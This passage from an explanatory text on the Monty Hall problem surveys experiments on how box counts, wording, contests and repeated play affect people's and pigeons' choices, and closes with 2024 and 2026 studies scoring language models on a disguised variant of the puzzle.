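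The fourth experiment removed the first pick. One box stood on table A and the rest on table B. The host opened all but one of the boxes on table B, avoiding the prize, and then asked the student to choose. The chances were the same as before.

| Boxes | Chose the better box after a first pick | Chose the better box without a first pick |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 16 | 16 of 32 |
| 100 | 8 of 16 | 22 of 29 |

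With three boxes and no first pick, the students split evenly, as expected of people who believe the odds are even. With 100 boxes, about three quarters chose the better box. That share is hard to explain by indifference, and it is the best evidence in these experiments that the boxes themselves had an effect. Most of those who chose the better box and gave an estimate still put its chance at 0.5.

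This comparison alone can't separate regret from distrust, because a crafty host can't lure a student away from a first pick they never made. The probability estimates are more useful. With 100 boxes, a host who makes an offer only when the first pick matches the prize box could make one in at most 1 game in 100. Getting an offer should therefore have made a suspicious student trust the host more and raise their estimate for the other box, but the typical estimate didn't change.

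### Wording that makes the host's choice easier to see

Krauss and Wang, in *The Psychology of the Monty Hall Problem*, kept the host's rule but changed how they presented it. To help readers, their version asked about frequencies instead of a single probability, got them to consider the possible arrangements of car and goats, had them take the host's point of view, and left out which door he opened. Readers new to the problem gave more correct answers with this version than with the ordinary wording. Kemmann (2024), in *Replication of Study 1 by Krauss & Wang*, notes that the original experiment also scored the reasons people gave. This is a useful check because so many people choose correctly while believing the odds are even.

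Taking the host's point of view makes it obvious that he is sometimes forced to open a particular door. Leaving out the door's number instead turns the question into one about the overall chance, which is easier to answer because readers need to consider only three arrangements of car and goats. This works for the standard host because the overall and conditional chances are equal, but it gives readers no practice at noticing when they differ.

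Wilcox's second experiment shows the drawback. Before meeting the biased host, three groups of 25 people read an explanation of the ordinary puzzle. One listed the possible arrangements, as Krauss and Wang had done. Another said that the opened door's share of the probability passes to the other unpicked door. The third taught people to count imagined games, as in the 300-game tables above. A fourth group read no explanation. The table shows how many people in each group chose each answer for the offered door.

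| Explanation of the ordinary puzzle | Correct answer, 10/11 | Ordinary answer, 2/3 | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the arrangements | 1 | 17 | 6 |
| Passing on the probability | 1 | 18 | 5 |
| Counting imagined games | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| None | 1 | 1 | 21 |

The first two explanations mostly replaced one fixed answer with another. Their readers would still be right to switch, because 10/11 and 2/3 are both above 1/2, but they hadn't learned to use the host's rule. Counting games worked better, though fewer than half of that group got the answer right. In Wilcox's first experiment, with the ordinary puzzle, training in the method raised the number who gave both correct probabilities from 0 to 16 out of 50. Wilcox didn't try a random host, for whom a memorised 2/3 would be wrong and could lead someone to misjudge a cash offer.

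Burns and Wieth (2004) recast the puzzle as a contest in which the competitor who has just won corresponds to the door the host leaves closed. In four experiments, people did better with versions involving competition. They were also better at answering questions about how the outcome came about, and those who answered them correctly were more likely to solve the puzzle in either form. Burns and Wieth conclude that the puzzle is hard because people miss its causal structure, in which the host's action depends on both the first pick and the car's position. A similar dependence is familiar from contests, where people know that the result depends on who competed.

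The contest also removes the host, so people may have improved partly because they were less suspicious. The link with the causal questions supports Burns and Wieth's explanation, because trusting the organisers wouldn't by itself help anyone answer them. But Gelman's worry that people back the winner for the wrong reason still applies to the choices.

### Learning from repeated games

People switch more often after playing many times. In a 50-game version of Granberg and Brown's experiment, the switching rate levelled off after about 20 games at roughly two thirds. A player who switches in two thirds of games, chosen at random, wins 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 of all games, or about 56%, while switching every time would win 67%.

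Distrust of the host doesn't easily explain this either. After 20 games in which the host has offered a switch every time, a contestant has strong evidence that he doesn't offer it only when the first pick is right. Players who feared a trick should by then have stopped worrying and switched in every game.

Herbranson and Schroeder (2010) gave pigeons a version of the Monty Hall problem with three lit keys and a reward of grain. The birds switched in about a third of trials on the first day and in 96% after a month. When the experimenters changed the rewards so that staying earned more grain, the birds learned to stay. People who played 200 rounds of a similar game were switching only about two thirds of the time by the end.

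The pigeons responded to how often each action was rewarded and had not solved the puzzle better than people do. The host's rule affected them only through those rewards. Such a learner would adapt to a new host after enough games but couldn't work out the implications of his rule from a description. It could also miss details of the rule. A simple tally of wins would be the same for Lazy Monty as for the standard host, and only a learner who kept a separate tally for each opened door would discover his habit.

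People can also learn to switch without understanding why. In *Reasoning in the Monty Hall problem*, experience with a card version made people more likely to switch but didn't improve their grasp of the probabilities. In a later study, capuchins, rhesus monkeys and people all soon learned to switch in a computer game with three or eight doors. When the same people then read the puzzle in words, they tended to stick with their first choice, regardless of the number of doors.

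### The contestant who wants a sheep

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, gave language models a disguised version in which the usual answer is wrong. Behind three doors are a car, an ordinary sheep and a sheep that a billionaire will pay a fortune to recover. The contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host knows where the car is but can't tell the sheep apart, and he opens an unpicked sheep door, choosing at random if there are two. The contestant sees that it is the ordinary sheep. In 300 games, with each prize behind the first pick in 100, this happens as follows:

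| Behind the first pick | Host shows the ordinary sheep | Behind the other closed door |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable sheep | 100 | Car |
| Car | 50 | Valuable sheep |
| Ordinary sheep | 0 | – |

Staying therefore wins 100 games out of 150, or 2/3, and the companion paper, *Counterintuitive Problems in Discrete Probability* (2026), derives the same answer. The host is following his standard rule, and the other closed door still hides the car two times in three. Only the contestant's aim has changed, so the puzzle is a good test of whether a solver works through the probabilities, but not of whether the solver would notice a different host.

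Avena and colleagues tested models available in the first half of 2026 from eight developers, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, four times on every problem. Several answered "switch", but the paper's discussion of the puzzle doesn't name them. Across all 20 counterintuitive problems, the average score was 0.59, compared with 0.96 on standard exercises, and the best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, scored 0.84. Familiar wording also mattered in an older test. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave the ordinary puzzle to seven models from 2023, ten times each. An easier wording that helps people did not help the models. GPT-4 named the puzzle in nine of ten runs with the classic wording and in none with the easier one.
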